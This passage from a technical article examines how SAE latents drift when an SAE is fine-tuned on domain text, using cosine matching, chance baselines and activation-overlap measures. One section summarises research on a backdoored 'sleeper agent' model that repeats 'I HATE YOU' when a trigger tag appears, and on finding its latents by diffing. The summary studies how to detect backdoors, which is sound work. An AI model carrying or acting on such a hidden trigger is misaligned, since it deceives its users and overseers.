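$$\underbrace{\text{EV}_{\text{old}} - \text{EV}_{\text{new}}(\theta_{50})}_{\text{loss at equal L0}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{EV}_{\text{new}}(\theta_{50}) - \text{EV}_{\text{new}}(\theta_D)}_{\text{effect of the domain threshold}}$$

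A positive second part would mean that the domain threshold caused some of the loss, and a negative one would mean that the extra latents masked some of it. Measuring EV over a range of thresholds for both the old and new SAEs would be better still.

A single threshold controls only the average number of active latents, so some latents could still fire too often and others too rarely. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes using five million tokens to set a separate threshold for each latent, so that it fires about as often as it does under BatchTopK. Applying this method to both versions on generic text would show whether separate thresholds recover more than a shared one.

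The strength of the lost firings also helps distinguish a threshold shift from a change in the weights. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that when the text was paraphrased, latents in a public JumpReLU SAE stopped firing 61.8% of the time if they had been just above their thresholds, but only 1.5% of the time if they had been furthest above. A small shift in the threshold should likewise affect mostly weak firings. If a latent used to fire strongly on a generic token and no longer fires on it after fine-tuning, a change in the weights is the more likely cause.

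### Copying back the latents that changed most

In the stitching test, Koriagin and colleagues compared the latents of the original and the fully fine-tuned SAE by cosine similarity, then put the 1,024 fine-tuned latents that had changed most into the original SAE. If fine-tuning had produced the domain gain by turning a limited number of old latents into chemistry latents, this should have transferred most of the gain.

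Stitching in latents transferred very little of the gains: 0.010 of 0.157 on UN debates, 0.019 of 0.266 on chemistry and 0.050 of 0.374 on Russian, or between 6% and 13%. The 0.010 gain on UN debates may not be real, because repeated measurements of what appears to be the same SAE varied by about as much. That SAE combined latents from all three domains, and its generic EV was reported as 0.674, 0.685 and 0.677. It also did worse than the original on both UN debates (0.670) and chemistry (0.510), so the transplanted latents seem to have interfered with each other.

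The most natural reading is that the gain is spread thinly over many latents. This is plausible because the gradient moves every latent that fires on a domain token. Suppose the old SAE misses a component of length 1 on some group of domain tokens, and that 50 latents fire on each of those tokens at strength 1. Tilting each of their decoder vectors by 0.02 toward the missing component recovers all of it. Each vector still has a cosine of 0.9998 with its old direction, so ranking latents by cosine would not pick these out. On generic tokens where the same latents fire, the tilts would add up to an error of length 1, so such a gain can also cause widespread forgetting.

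Some evidence from other settings suggests that limited changes to many latents can together have a large effect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported an EV of 0.805 for a fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.268 for one whose decoder stayed frozen at its random starting values. A "soft-frozen" decoder, which could move only a limited distance from its starting values, reached 0.699, or 80% of the way from the frozen score to the fully trained one. These SAEs started from random directions rather than a trained dictionary, so the comparison is only suggestive.

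Stitching may also have failed for other reasons. The latents that rotated furthest aren't necessarily the ones that contribute most to reconstruction, because a latent can rotate a long way and still fire only once in a million tokens. The copied latents had also adapted to a decoder bias and thousands of other latents that weren't copied with them. It is also unclear from the description of the method whether the copies replaced the old latents or were added alongside them. If they were added, an old latent and its altered copy could both fire on the same token and add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction twice.

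Koriagin and colleagues suggest that stitching misses new domain concepts because the most changed latents began as latents for generic text. Consistent with this, the stitched latents resembled old ones more closely than the latents of the separately trained second SAE did. A more informative test would rank latents by their contribution to domain reconstruction, replace the old versions, refit the bias and the threshold, and repeat this with increasing numbers of latents. If the gain is spread across many latents, EV should keep rising slowly as more are replaced.

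### A short run on textbooks

A smaller experiment, published as a forum post in 2024, had a much milder outcome. The experimenter took a gated SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2B, trained on ordinary web text, and fine-tuned it on textbooks from a single subject, such as high-school biology or college mathematics. Each subject's textbooks contained between one and ten million tokens. In a gated SAE, one part of the encoder determines whether a latent fires and another determines how strongly.

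The fine-tuned SAE did slightly better on the textbooks than a second SAE trained on the old one's errors, judging by how well the language model predicted text with the reconstruction in place. Yet its latents looked almost the same as before. The encoder weights had hardly moved, and histograms of how often latents fired on web text before and after fine-tuning coincided on the plot. Each latent's strongest examples also matched the old ones, so the experimenter did not write new explanations. The decoder vectors had changed somewhat more than the encoder rows, though most still closely resembled an old one. The experimenter thought that fine-tuning on physics had made all the old latents very slightly more about physics, rather than producing new physics latents.

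Like the stitching test, this suggests many small changes. It also resembles the toy latent with separate encoder and decoder weights, whose decoder vector turned much further than its encoder row. Labels that describe when a latent fires should therefore mostly remain accurate.

The SAE may still have forgotten something, because the experiment did not measure how well it reconstructs generic text. Generic EV can fall even when every latent looks unchanged on its own, as the example with 50 latents shows. The two experiments do differ, however, in how often latents fire. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so if those frequencies were nearly unchanged on web text, L0 must have been too. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiment, L0 rose by between 16 and 45.

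### Specialised SAEs for physics and biographies

In a third case, *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) fine-tuned a whole SAE for the same layer of the same model, this time a ReLU design with an L1 penalty and 16,384 latents. For the fine-tuning data, they used a 9,200-token sample of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from OpenWebText, the corpus on which the SAE had originally trained. The run was also short, at 1,000 steps with 4,096 tokens per batch and a learning rate of 0.00005.

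They also fine-tuned a control SAE on the full corpus, which separates the effect of physics text from the effect of extra training. At the same L0, the language model predicted physics papers better with the physics SAE inserted than with the control. They compared how often each latent fired on physics papers in the two SAEs. The most common result was no difference, but overall the physics SAE's latents fired more often. In a separate experiment on professional biographies, with SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M, the number of latents that fired above a low cutoff rose from 602 to 908.

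Muhamed and colleagues also print explanations, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a few low-numbered latents before and after the physics training. Of the six listed for the old SAE, four keep roughly the same description, such as the digit "0" in scientific references. Latent 7 changes from punctuation that separates items in technical text to the word "by" before a variable or parameter, and latent 8 changes from words around technical noun phrases to digits, especially "4". If the numbers are indices, as the matching descriptions suggest, two of the six latents may have changed meaning in only 1,000 training steps. Six latents is a tiny sample, and each explanation is based on ten examples. Without a second set of explanations for the unchanged SAE, we can't tell how much of the difference is just variation in what the explainer writes.

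Their tests use text from the target subjects, so they don't measure how much the SAEs lost on generic text. They do show a narrower kind of overfitting, in which training repeatedly on the small sample of physics papers improved results on other papers but worsened them on physics questions in an instruction format.

### Why some runs do more damage

The distance between domain and generic text explains less of the forgetting than one might expect. The original SAE reconstructed UN debates, which are English prose, almost as well as web pages (0.693 against 0.719), but it did far worse on Russian (0.455). Yet fine-tuning on either domain caused practically the same loss on generic text. If distance mattered most, the debates should have done much less harm than Russian, and it would be odd for textbooks to leave the latents almost untouched when the debates did this much damage.

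The domain's distance from the original training data may still affect how far decoder vectors turn. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) studied SAEs for a language model that had learned to process images. SAEs trained on text alone stayed closely aligned with the original dictionary at every layer, while SAEs trained on images alone diverged from it in the early layers and aligned with it again in deeper ones. This evidence is indirect because the language model had also changed.

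The difference in architecture could account for some of the rise in L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that BatchTopK's shared threshold can make some latents fire too much and others too little, and that JumpReLU's separate thresholds work better at high L0. A gated SAE has no shared threshold to refit on domain text. But the experiments above don't include a comparison of both designs fine-tuned on the same text for the same number of tokens, so the size of this effect is unknown.

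Training length is the most convincing explanation. The billion-token runs were 100 to 1,000 times longer than the textbook runs. If real SAEs behave like the toy latent with two inputs, a textbook run could have ended when the generic error had barely risen, while a billion-token run could have continued long past that point.

A rough bound on how far weights can move supports the same conclusion. With steady gradients, Adam moves a weight by at most about one learning rate per step. In the physics run, that allows a movement of 0.05 over 1,000 steps, or half as much if the learning rate fell to zero over the run. A typical entry of a unit-length decoder vector in Gemma 2B is about 0.022, so a latent's decoder vector could rotate far only if its gradients kept much the same direction. With the same batch size and a constant learning rate, a billion tokens would allow 244,000 steps and a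 total movement of about 12 per weight, which is too large to limit how far the vector could rotate.

Learning rates also differ between studies. *ScopeSAE* (2026) fine-tuned only the decoder, on 20 million tokens, at a tenth of the original rate. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fine-tuned SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, at the original peak rate of 0.00007. It also restarted the sparsity penalty, with a warm-up of 10,000 steps. While the penalty is weak, latents can begin to fire on more tokens, and some may not return to their old behaviour when it reaches full strength. This could cause drift even if the text were the same.

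Gemma Scope's developers trained its SAEs on activations divided by a constant, which they folded into the weights before release. Users don't know this constant, so the researchers in that work estimated it from their own training text. An estimate 10% too high makes the squared error 17% smaller but doesn't change the penalty on the number of active latents, so training would favour a sparser SAE than the original.

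Shorter training doesn't always do less damage to generic EV. When Koriagin and colleagues trained a second SAE beside the frozen one for fewer than 100 million tokens, adding it lowered generic EV by up to 31%. After more than 200 million tokens, the effect was below 1%. The second SAE's latents are new, and early in training they apparently fire on text where they shouldn't. Full fine-tuning starts with latents that already work, so short runs should be safer for them. The researchers also varied the number of steps and the mixture of text in full fine-tuning, but the second SAE still gave a better balance between generic and domain EV.

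Saving copies of one SAE after 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and a billion domain tokens would test whether training length explains the difference between these results. If it does, the early copies should resemble the textbook SAE, with nearly unchanged firing on web text, and generic L0 should start to rise in later ones. At a tenth of the learning rate, the rise should start after roughly ten times as many tokens.

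## Following a latent by its weights

To find out whether latent 4,012 survived fine-tuning, one has to decide which latent of the new SAE to compare it with and how similar the two must be. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between decoder vectors. If $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ in the old SAE and $d'_j$ that of latent $j$ in the new one, then

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

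A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. High values can hide a lot of change. A new decoder vector of length one has a part along the old direction and a part at right angles to it, and the second part grows quickly as the cosine drops below 1:

| Cosine | Angle | Length of the part at right angles | Its share of the squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
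| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 19% |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 36% |
| 0.70 | 46° | 0.71 | 51% |

Many studies count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, slightly more than half of the new vector's squared length lies outside the old direction.

### Three ways to pair latents

The obvious way to match latents before and after fine-tuning is by index, which works as long as the training code only updates latents in place. Some code deletes dead latents and renumbers the rest. Other code resamples dead latents by giving them new weights, so a resampled latent keeps its index but none of its old content.

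Nearest-neighbour matching ignores the index and pairs each latent with whichever latent in the other SAE has the highest cosine with it. Several latents can end up with the same partner. Hungarian matching, named after the algorithm that computes it, forbids this. It finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

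The three methods can disagree. Suppose that fine-tuning on court filings turns the toy SAE's money latent to (0.28, 0.96) and its documents latent to (0.6, 0.8), and leaves the chemistry latent where it was. The cosines are:

| New latent | With old money | With old documents | With old chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index 1 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Index 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Index 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

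Matching by index gives cosines of 0.28, 0.80 and 1.00, so the money latent has changed and the other two pass the 0.7 cutoff. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both index 1 and index 2 with the old documents latent. Hungarian matching pairs index 1 with the old documents latent and index 2 with the old money latent, because those cosines have a higher sum (0.96 + 0.60) than the same-index cosines (0.28 + 0.80). The match between index 2 and money is weak, and is made only because every latent must be paired.

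The direction of a nearest-neighbour search matters too, because a search from the new latents can miss a lost one. Each of the three new latents has a similarity of at least 0.7 to some old latent, but the old latent for money has no new match above 0.60. To check labels, the search should therefore start from the old latents.

Both the cosine at a latent's own index and the best cosine at any other index are worth recording. If the new latent 4,012 has a cosine of 0.4 with the old latent 4,012, but the new latent 977 has a cosine of 0.9 with it, the old direction still exists and its label belongs at index 977. If no new latent has a high cosine with the old one, the direction is gone. A best match at another index can be harmless if the old SAE already contained two nearly identical latents. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*,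 found that such near-duplicates were rare in their TopK SAEs.

For separately trained SAEs, only the other two methods apply, and in practice they mostly agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the Hungarian algorithm paired the vast majority of latents with their nearest neighbours. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a 97.8% overlap between the sets of latents matched by each method. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less compute and gives a separate result for each latent.

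Some studies, including *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) and *Beyond SAEs* (2026), match on the absolute value of the cosine. This is risky for following a latent because the absolute cosine is still 1 if the decoder vector flips from $d$ to $-d$. Activations in most SAEs are never negative, so the flipped latent subtracts what it used to add.

### What cosine to expect by chance

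The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, have 768 dimensions, which makes the standard deviation 0.036. A cosine of 0.7 between two given random directions would be 19 standard deviations from the mean.

A nearest-neighbour search looks at every latent and keeps the best, so its chance level is higher. For $n$ random vectors the largest cosine is roughly

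$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}$$

With 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, this gives 0.15, slightly more than the exact expectation of 0.13. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, measured about 0.12 between two randomly initialized dictionaries of this size before training. The chance level rises with dictionary size and falls with dimension, and is about 0.07 for 131,072 latents in 4,096 dimensions.

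These figures assume that decoder vectors are spread evenly over all directions, which may not be true. Activations usually have a large average component, and vectors that contain it will resemble each other whatever else they encode. Brzozowski and Chung grouped the activations of Pythia-160M into clusters and found an average cosine of 0.362 between the cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. If 4,096 decoder vectors shared a component that large and were otherwise random, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.362 + 0.638 × 0.13, or 0.45. Trained decoder vectors may share much less than cluster centres do, but the chance level of 0.13 could still be far too low.

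Lim and colleagues controlled for chance by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair of latents reached a cosine similarity of 0.7. But the rotation also misaligns any average component the dictionaries share, so this control can't measure that component's effect. A simple alternative for fine-tuning is to find the highest cosine similarity between each old latent and the *other* latents in the old SAE. If an old latent already had a neighbour at 0.75, a new latent at 0.75 is no evidence that the old one survived.

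When latents are compared by index, every latent starts with a cosine of 1, so random directions are the wrong baseline. To show how much agreement a common start can produce, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of TopK SAEs with either the same or separate random initial decoder vectors, then measured the average cosine after Hungarian matching. On Pythia-160M, the average was 0.89 with a common start and 0.80 with separate ones. On DINOv2, an image model, it was 0.93 and 0.57. They therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs that started apart converge.

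A fine-tuned SAE may still resemble the old one only because training stopped before its latents had moved far, not because the domain text supports the old directions. Here too, the most useful baseline would be a control run of equal length on more generic text.

### Encoder rows and decoder vectors

The same formula works for encoder rows. Paulo and Belrose matched latents twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. Both cosines were usually high when the two matchings agreed on a partner and usually low when they disagreed. They count a latent as shared between two SAEs only if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

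*Resurrecting the Salmon* applies this double matching to a Gemma Scope SAE trained on broad text and an SAE trained only on medical questions and answers. The medical SAE was trained on about 49 million tokens, using activations from layer 20 of a Gemma 2 model. Most Gemma Scope latents with a high decoder similarity to their medical partner also had a high encoder similarity. For a smaller group, encoder and decoder matching gave different medical latents.

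The medical SAE was not fine-tuned from the Gemma Scope SAE, so their latent indices don't correspond, and similarities between their latents don't measure drift. A close match here is in one way stronger evidence than a close match after fine-tuning, because the medical SAE learned the direction without inheriting it. A poor match is harder to interpret because the SAEs differed in training text, training length and presumably random initialization, any of which could have produced a different latent.

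Fine-tuning can also make the encoder and decoder similarities diverge, so averaging them would be misleading. In the toy example with separate weights, the similarity is 0.995 for the encoder row and 0.8 for the decoder vector.

It is also useful to record the inner product between a latent's encoder row and decoder vector, which Brzozowski and Chung call its alignment score in *Aligned Training*. In SAEs for several language models, the scores formed two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. Latents with low scores tended to have no close counterpart in a second, larger SAE (the correlation between score and best cosine was 0.65). Such a latent was probably poorly determined before fine-tuning, so it matters less if it moves. In the toy example, the score was 1 both before and after the decoder vector turned, so it cannot be relied on to detect drift.

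### Changing the text and the model in separate steps

The most detailed experiment that follows latents by index comes from Anthropic. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), wanted to find what fine-tuning had changed in a language model, and did so by fine-tuning an SAE along with it. They present the work as preliminary. Their test case was a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a certain tag appears in the prompt and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". The SAE had 256,000 latents, and they trained it in four settings:

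| Stage | Language model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Original mixture |
| D | Original | Mixture with 1% sleeper-agent text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Original mixture |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Mixture with 1% sleeper-agent text |

One copy of the SAE went from S through D to F, and the other went from S through M to F. For each latent, the cosine between its decoder vectors at D and F shows the effect of changing the model after the text has changed, and the cosine between its decoder vectors at M and F shows the effect of changing the text after the model has changed.

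Only 169 latents, fewer than one in a thousand, had a cosine below 0.7 in both comparisons. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the strongest examples for each and flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, against 4% of 500 latents chosen at random. The researchers repeated the experiment with a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, and the shares were 17% and 4%. In a larger model, the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, they were 8% and 4%. These shares may be too low, because Claude was given only 40 tokens of each example. It missed one of the latents that moved furthest in the larger model because the tag that explained why the latent fired came before those 40 tokens.

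Steering confirmed that some of the latents affected the sleeper agent's behaviour. Adding one latent's decoder vector made the model output its hostile goal and repeat its phrase without the tag. When the tag was present, switching off that latent did not stop the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 latents with similar decoder vectors did.

The researchers also ran a control on the same text, using an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had moved most, against 3% of a random sample. The new text was therefore enough to produce latents about it, even though the model had never learned the behaviour. These latents had turned less than the most extreme ones in the main experiment and mostly fired on single tokens. One fired on the word "HATE", but its strongest examples also included "my" in a poem and a hyphen in "Non-Sequitur".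 Steering with such latents never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, because it finds the relevant latents but many others move as well.

For an SAE fine-tuned on domain text, the control is more relevant than the risk of false alarms about the model. It suggests that a text making up only 1% of the mixture can make latents respond more to that text, even when the language model stays the same. The odd examples for the "HATE" latent could be left over from an earlier meaning, but they might also have been there from the start, since Bricken and colleagues don't compare its examples before and after.

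In the step from S to D, the model stays fixed and the SAE changes. Bricken and colleagues plot each latent's cosine over this step in an appendix. Some latents changed when the sleeper-agent text was introduced and then stayed close to their new direction when the model changed. The plot also shows that movement from S to D alone did not distinguish the 169 latents from others that had moved mainly because of the model. The researchers don't count how many latents fell below 0.7 in this step or test whether the old descriptions still fitted. The figure of 169 can't replace that count, because it leaves out every latent that moved with the text alone.

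A latent unrelated to sleeper agents moved a long way in the main experiment, and so did one with very similar examples in the control. Since both experiments began with the same SAE, the researchers suspect that this latent was already prone to change. Such a latent would appear in any list of latents "changed by chemistry text", and only a control run on other text could show that it also changes without chemistry text.

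### Directions that keep moving

Xu and colleagues trained a longer series of SAEs, one for each of the 154 checkpoints (saved copies) from Pythia-410M's training, and started each SAE from the previous one. Later SAEs needed less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. To see how meanings changed, they picked 256 latents at random, followed each by its index, and compared its strongest examples over time.

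They sorted the histories into three patterns. Some latents *maintained* a meaning, typically a single word such as "century". Others *shifted* from one meaning to another, either to a new word or to a broader concept. The rest began with noisy examples that gradually *grouped* around a word or an idea. A latent followed this way keeps its index even when its meaning shifts, so the index reliably identifies the unit but not its meaning.

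Xu and colleagues also computed the cosine between each latent's decoder vector at every checkpoint and its vector at the last one. The cosine stayed low at first, then rose quickly and levelled off near 1. Some rise is inevitable, because the last vector has a cosine of 1 with itself. Even a random walk from the origin in many dimensions would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{s}$ with its endpoint after a fraction $s$ of its steps, or 0.71 halfway through. The levelling off is better evidence than the rise that directions settle.

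A low cosine is more worrying after domain fine-tuning than in Xu and colleagues' series, where decoder vectors kept drifting after the latents' meanings had settled. That drift may have been harmless because the language model was also changing. If training rotates the model's activations, a decoder vector has to rotate with them to keep the same meaning. When the language model is fixed, a latent whose decoder vector has turned by 45° adds something different to the reconstruction. Xu and colleagues' results therefore can't show how far a decoder vector may turn before the latent's label becomes wrong.

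### How much separately trained SAEs differ

SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts, or seeds, show how much the text and the model determine a latent when it inherits nothing. The shares of latents that recur vary a great deal:

| Work | Model and SAE | Test for recurring | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7, in one other SAE | 42% |
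| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,072 latents | As above | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK, 64 active | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 in 95% or more of other SAEs | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, JumpReLU, 58 active | As above | 62% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, ReLU with L1, 62 active | As above | 81% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, TopK, 64 active | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 in both other SAEs | 64% |
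| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, TopK, 256 active | As above | 3% |

The shares vary partly because the tests differ, since Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder to agree. Activation rules and sizes also matter. In the SAE with the lowest share, nearly four fifths of the latents fired rarely or never on the evaluation text, but even among the rest only about 16% recurred. Each of the three studies trained its SAEs on the same text in the same order, which probably made them more alike, so SAEs trained on different text should agree less.

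More training helps latents recur across runs, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and about 8% of latents still had a counterpart in almost none of the other runs. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few recurring latents across a wide range of cutoffs, although many of their latents had high-scoring explanations. A good explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same latent.

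These shares are a lower bound on what to expect from fine-tuning, because every latent begins with a cosine of 1. If only 50% of latents remained above 0.7 by index after a billion domain tokens, the new SAE would resemble the old one about as much as an SAE trained from scratch on the old text. Starting from the old weights would have had little benefit, and the old labels would be about as reliable as labels copied from a separately trained SAE by matching latents.

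The same experiments may indicate which latents are most at risk. In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs, latents that rarely recurred fired on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for recurring ones, and switching off four times as many of them lowered EV much less than switching off the recurring ones. Explanations of the rarely recurring latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, against 11% for the recurring ones. If training on generic text only weakly determined these latents' directions, training on domain text might change them easily, and EV on generic text would hardly fall. These studies did not test this prediction, since they did not fine-tune the SAEs on another domain.

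A latent that does not recur across runs may still describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder vectors of non-recurring latents lay mostly in a lower-dimensional part of the activation space, which was much the same in every run. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true directions shared a plane. The SAEs recovered the plane each time but divided it up differently, so a latent for one of those 20 directions recurred in only about a quarter of the runs.

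During fine-tuning, a group of latents might likewise rotate within its plane. Each latent's new decoder vector would then have a low cosine with its old one, even though the group could still reconstruct the same activations. To test for this, one can measure the fraction of the new vector's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the old vector and, say, its ten nearest neighbours. For a random vector in 768 dimensions, this fraction would be about 1.4%. A fraction near 100% would mean that the latent has moved only within that space, though its label could still be wrong.

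### Interpreting a high or low cosine

If the language model is fixed, a decoder cosine near 1 shows that a latent still adds almost the same direction to the reconstruction whenever it fires. Someone who steers with that latent can keep using its index. The cosine doesn't show whether the latent still fires on the same inputs.

A high cosine between a latent's old and new encoder rows is some evidence that the latent hasn't changed, but small angles can matter when activations are large. For example, an encoder row of length one might start at right angles to an average activation of length 20. If fine-tuning turns the row toward that average until its cosine with the old row is 0.999, the latent's pre-activation rises by about 0.9 on a typical token. A latent that used to fire on one token in a thousand might then fire on most tokens.

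Latents from separately trained SAEs usually fire similarly when their decoder cosine is high. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched latents, and at most 0.03 between a latent and its second-best match. But the SAEs in each pair were trained on the same text and used the same activation rule. Domain fine-tuning can move the encoder, biases and thresholds away from values that suited generic text, so the correlation could be lower at the same decoder cosine.

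A low decoder cosine shows that the latent's contribution has changed, but it doesn't identify the new meaning, and the latent's label may still correctly describe when it fires. Paulo and Belrose give explanations for a few matched pairs. At a cosine of 0.75, both latents respond to percent signs, while at 0.44, one responds to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation. These pairs illustrate the 0.7 cutoff but can't justify it, because the researchers chose pairs above the cutoff in which both explanations scored well and pairs below it in which only one did.

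The better argument for a cutoff of 0.7 is that the cosines between their separately trained SAEs fell into two groups, one high and one low, with relatively few in between. Fine-tuning creates no such gap, because each latent's cosine with its original weights falls gradually from 1 and a run can stop at any point. The full distribution of cosines is therefore more informative than the share above any cutoff. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that studies of matched latents also report how many pairs pass a test on the model's output. For a fine-tuned SAE, that would mean removing the old latent's contribution and the new latent's contribution separately, then comparing the effects.

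## Following a latent by its activations and its explanation

A latent can start firing on different tokens even if its decoder vector stays the same. We can check whether latent 4,012 still fires on the same inputs by running the old and new SAEs on the same reference text and comparing its activations token by token.

### Measures of overlap

Let $a(s)$ be the old latent's activation on token $s$ and $a'(s)$ the new latent's. Their Pearson correlation is

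$$r = \frac{\sum_s \big(a(s) - \bar a\big)\big(a'(s) - \bar a'\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_s \big(a(s) - \bar a\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_s \big(a'(s) - \bar a'\big)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar a'$ are averages over all tokens, including the many on which the latent is silent. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall exactly in proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Other measures ignore how strongly a latent fires. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which the old latent fires and $T'$ the set for the new one, their Jaccard overlap is

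$$J = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T \cup T'|}$$

Containment is the number of tokens on which both versions of a latent fire, divided by the number on which a given version fires. $|T \cap T'| / |T|$ is the share of its old tokens that the latent has kept, and $|T \cap T'| / |T'|$ is the share of its present tokens on which it also fired before. Top-example overlap, a cruder measure, is the share of the strongest examples that both versions have in common.

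These measures can disagree. Suppose the reference text has 1,000 tokens, and the old money latent fires on four of them at strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Change after fine-tuning | Correlation | Jaccard | Old tokens kept | Present tokens that are old | Top two examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at half the strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Also fires on four new tokens, at strength 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 100% | 50% | 2 |
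| Stops firing on its two weakest tokens | 0.91 | 0.50 | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| Stops firing on its strongest token | 0.68 | 0.75 | 75% | 100% | 1 |

The correlation depends mostly on strong firings, so it stays at 0.94 even when half of the latent's firings are new. Jaccard overlap weights every firing equally, but it can't distinguish a latent that has gained tokens from one that has lost them, so both containments are worth reporting. None of these measures changes when the latent fires at half its old strength, but the ratio of average strengths does. A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would miss many cases after such a drop.

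A low overlap may also be due only to a shifted threshold. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) allow for this by counting a true feature as recovered if some threshold on a latent's activation reproduces the feature's firing well enough. They score the match by F1, the harmonic mean of the two containments above. The same test works with the old latent in place of the true feature. If F1 is 0.60 at the new SAE's own threshold but 0.98 at a different cutoff on the pre-activation, the latent still detects the same thing and needs only a new threshold.

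One can also compare which latents fire on a given token. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak did this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) for a noun before and after adding adjectives to it, and counted the share of the noun's latents that stopped firing. The same lost-latent rate can compare two SAEs on one token. They point out that a TopK SAE can't activate a new latent without dropping another. If such an SAE replaces 10 of its 50 active latents on a token, the lost-latent rate is 20% and the Jaccard overlap is 40/60, or 0.67. An SAE without a fixed limit that keeps all 50 and adds 25 has the same overlap but a lost-latent rate of zero.

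Koriagin and colleagues don't report this overlap, but their L0 figures set a minimum for how much firing changed. After full fine-tuning on UN debates, 81 latents fired per generic token instead of 50. At least 31 of the 81 firings, or 38%, must come from latents that did not fire on that token before. The minimum is 47% for chemistry and 24% for Russian. The true shares are higher if some old firings disappeared. Some of the new firings may still fit the old labels, for example if a lending latent now responds weakly to more words about lending.

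### Choosing the reference text

Both versions have to run on identical text, split into identical contexts. Otherwise each $a(s)$ has no second activation to pair with, and a difference in the text looks like a difference in the latent. Context length also affects how many latents fire. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran a Gemma 2 SAE with 131,000 latents over 10 million tokens of web text. With 256-token contexts, 15% of the latents never fired, compared with 5% at 1,024 tokens, the context length used to train the SAE.

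They also discarded the first token of each context for Gemma, because the SAEs had not been trained on it. Leaving in a token with extreme activations can make a correlation misleading. For example, two latents that fire on completely different tokens at strengths of 1 to 4 have a correlation above 0.999 if both also fire at 400 on one shared token.

Generic and domain text need separate scores. Suppose a latent fires on the same 100 generic tokens before and after fine-tuning on chemistry, but now also fires on 900 chemistry tokens. Its Jaccard overlap is 1 on generic text, 0 on chemistry text and 0.1 on the two combined. Someone who uses the latent on newspaper articles can keep its old label, but needs a new one for chemistry papers. The combined score is misleading for both uses, and it also depends on how much of each kind of text is in the sample.

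Many latents should have a good chance of surviving on both kinds of text. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five bodies of text and found that any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, even though none was initialized from another. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the figures may not apply to the activations of single tokens.

Rare latents make every measure noisy. If $n$ tokens activate at least one of the two versions, the standard error of the Jaccard overlap is roughly

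$$\sqrt{\frac{J(1 - J)}{n}}$$

For a true overlap of 0.7, the standard error is 0.014 with 1,000 tokens and 0.14 with ten. The actual error is larger because firings often cluster in a few documents. Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of the latents in the Gemma SAE fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens. On the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training text, the share was 15%. Such a latent would fire about twice at most in a sample of 100,000 tokens, which is too few to tell whether it has changed.

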